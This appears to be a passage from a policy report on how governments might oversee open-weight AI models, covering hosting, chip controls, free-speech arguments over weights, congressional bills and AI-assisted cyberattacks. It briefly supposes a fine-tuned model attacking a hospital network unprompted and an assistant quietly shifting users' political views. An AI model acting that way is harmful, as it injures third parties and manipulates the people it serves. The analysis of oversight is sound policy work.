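| Cloud and inference companies, which run models for customers | Which customers use which models; sometimes the conversations too | Use of a model on their servers | Foreign hosts or the customer's own hardware |
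| Chip suppliers | Who buys advanced chips | Some training of future models | Smuggling, rented computers and more efficient training |
| Employers and public purchasers | The software they buy, if suppliers name the model | Use at work or under public contracts | Undisclosed base models and staff's personal devices |
| Application stores | The app, its publisher and what the publisher declares | Installation through the store | Websites and, on many devices, direct installation |

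Inference companies have the best view of commercial use. OpenRouter can count the traffic each model receives, and its three most-used models in October were all Chinese. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers. The government could therefore learn a lot about business use from a few companies, without reading anyone's conversations.

Oversight would get worse if the government treated hosting Chinese models as an offence. Lawfare mentions making companies liable for hosting them. A large customer could respond by moving the model to its own servers, where no inference company would see it. Requiring companies to report which models their customers use would preserve more oversight than banning them from serving those models.

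Chip suppliers can influence future models but have almost no effect on existing ones. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November targets Chinese companies that rent computing power outside China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes this rule and the crackdown on distillation as serious threats to Chinese developers.

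Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical of chip controls, citing a growing grey market and training methods that need fewer chips. It predicts that people will get around any single point of control and recommends governing in several layers. Even a perfect chip rule would not reduce Kimi K3's current capabilities. A chip supplier also cannot tell whether a buyer is training a fair-minded assistant or one that spreads propaganda.

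Employers and public purchasers may have the most practical power over a model's behaviour. A city that buys a chatbot can require the supplier to name the base model, allow tests, correct faults and let the city test the corrected version. The contract would give the city something close to continuing oversight, but only of that chatbot. The city also has to ask the right questions. After a seven-month investigation that included document requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, the House committees still concluded that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track.

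App stores have limited control over which AI models apps use. Many AI apps send users' questions to a server, so the publisher can switch models without submitting a new version of the app. A store could require publishers to report such changes, but it would have trouble checking whether they did.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

An American law against publishing weights would almost certainly face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In the best-known precedent, from the 1990s, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals court sided with Bernstein because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew its opinion and the government settled, but other courts adopted the reasoning.

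Code can count as speech and still be restricted. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did.

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that the First Amendment does not generally protect sharing weights. A programmer can read source code and understand the idea, but no expert can do this with billions of numbers, and people share weights mainly so that computers can run them. Among the exceptions he allows, a restriction might violate users' rights if it prevented them from using the model at all, much as a ban on selling a video game would. This would matter if the government both stopped downloads of Kimi and barred American hosts from running it.

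In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) instead treats a language model's weights as a record of speech that its developers have selected and arranged. Like weights, a digital photograph is unreadable without software, but it is still considered expression. Paradis adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

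The disagreement affects how hard a restriction would be to defend in court. If Paradis is right, the government would have to show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts apply an easier test to laws that regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally. Under that test, the government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must not restrict more speech than necessary.

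Rozenshtein better explains why most people download weights, but R1's answers about Taiwan support Paradis's argument, since DeepSeek trained a point of view into the model. Courts have not yet settled even whether a model's answers are speech. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) reports that the first court to face that question said it was "not prepared" to decide at an early stage of the case, which later settled. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) sensibly recommends building speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide. These protections might include a short deadline for each licensing decision and a quick appeal to a court.

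A public body would have a harder time in court supervising a model's values than its dangerous abilities. If it blocked a model for writing working attacks on software, it could say that it was regulating what the model does, but blocking one for one-sided answers about an election would mean objecting to the opinions themselves. Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the constitution protects a company's choices about training data, alignment and guardrails, as well as Americans' right to receive ideas regardless of their source. On that view, American users could claim a right to read Kimi's answers even if Moonshot had no First Amendment rights of its own.

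A duty to disclose a base model would be easier to defend, but it too might be challenged in court. xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The Institute for Law & AI reports that a judge refused to block the law in March 2026 but cautioned that xAI might still win, and that the company appealed. The appeal may clarify how courts treat compulsory disclosures about AI.

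### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. The AI policy publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

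Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

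Approval before release is the most valuable of these powers for open weights, because a later block would at best stop the developer and American hosts from distributing the model further. Evaluators inside a company such as Meta could see a model's training data and earlier versions, which would help them judge whether the company had really removed dangerous knowledge.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would be difficult to apply to derivatives. Suppose Meta publishes a model, a stranger fine-tunes it, and the new version attacks a hospital's network without anyone telling it to. Meta might argue that the stranger caused the behaviour, and the stranger might be impossible to find. Meta would probably stop publishing weights if it were liable for every derivative, but the hospital might have nobody to sue if Meta were liable for none.

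None of these powers would work well on Moonshot, which trains and publishes its models abroad. A Commerce Department regulator couldn't put evaluators in Moonshot's offices without its consent, and an order to delay a release would depend on the Chinese government's cooperation. The regulator could still keep the model out of federal contracts and off American servers. But if American developers had to follow much stricter rules, users abroad might choose Chinese models. Just Security makes this argument against shutting down open-weight development in the United States. It argues that most governments, universities and startups can't build frontier models and will use whichever open ones are available.

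### Copies outside every point of control

Someone who saved GLM-5.2 in July can run it on a private machine without contacting Z.AI, Hugging Face or a cloud company again. They can also retrain it and never upload the result, in which case the derivative wouldn't appear on any public list or hosting platform. If the owner used it only to write code or sort invoices, there would usually be no reason to look for it.

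Large companies can keep models out of public view too. Thomson Reuters runs its retrained Qwen entirely on its own infrastructure, and the public knows about it because the company chose to disclose it. An American regulator could at least question Thomson Reuters, which has offices and lawyers, but not an anonymous person with a home computer or a foreign company whose government refused to help.

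Investigators are most likely to learn of a private copy after someone has used it to cause harm. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold model access.

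A victim of such an attack may see stolen passwords, strange commands and an intruder working unusually fast, but these signs don't necessarily identify the model. An attack planned by a downloaded model could look much the same as one planned by a hosted model through a resold account. A company that hosts the model may find the attacker's requests in its logs and close the account, but if the attacker runs the model privately, investigators may have to seize the attacker's computer to learn which model it was and whether anyone had retrained it.

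Public reports sometimes identify the model used in an attack. Over a few days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Knowing this could help banks prepare, since their security teams can run the same tool against their own systems.

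The Chinese government has more influence over Chinese developers than any other government has. Uren reports that Beijing may restrict exports of new open-weight models, and suspects that it will grow uneasy as companies publish more dangerous ones. Export restrictions could slow the supply of new models, but Beijing would impose them for its own reasons.

### Acting on harms instead of models

Many supporters of open weights think governments are trying to control the wrong thing. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) recommended enforcing the law against concrete harms after they happen, whether the model was open or closed. *Responsibility follows control* compares AI to road safety, where each rule applies to whoever controls the relevant part: carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers need licences, and a bar can lose its licence or be sued for serving someone who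 is visibly drunk.

A big practical advantage of this approach is that a hospital can fix its own network without knowing which model the next attacker will use. The National Cyber Security Centre found that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for spreading defensive AI tools widely, and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 shows how valuable they can be. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that restricting open models won't stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced capabilities, so institutions have to become more resilient in any case.

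The approach is less convincing where a single successful attack could be catastrophic. A court can punish someone who releases a dangerous virus, but only if investigators find them, and by then the virus may have spread. Stronger defences against disease are worth building even if AI is never used in an attack. But they take years to build, and Amodei is right that nobody should assume they will keep up with the models.

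Changes in people's values are hard to oversee for a different reason. Suppose a popular assistant makes its users slightly more trusting of one government, or slightly less willing to hear that they are wrong. No single answer breaks a law or injures anyone, so there is no crime to prosecute and no obvious victim who could sue. There may be no "target" to protect either, because the users like the assistant and many might deny that it had influenced them.

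The effect would also be hard to measure. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could easily miss a two-point change in opinion. A much larger poll might detect the change but couldn't show whether the assistant, the news or something else had caused it. If the assistant were an open-weight model running inside dozens of differently branded apps, researchers might not know which respondents had used it.

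A public body could do better by studying the assistants directly. It could ask the most popular ones the same questions every month and publish how their answers change. It could also run experiments in which volunteers use different assistants for several weeks and then answer questions about their views. The experiments would show whether an assistant shifted the volunteers' opinions, and let the public debate the effect before it became widespread. But the monthly tests would miss models that companies run only for their own staff and models that people have retrained at home to agree with them.
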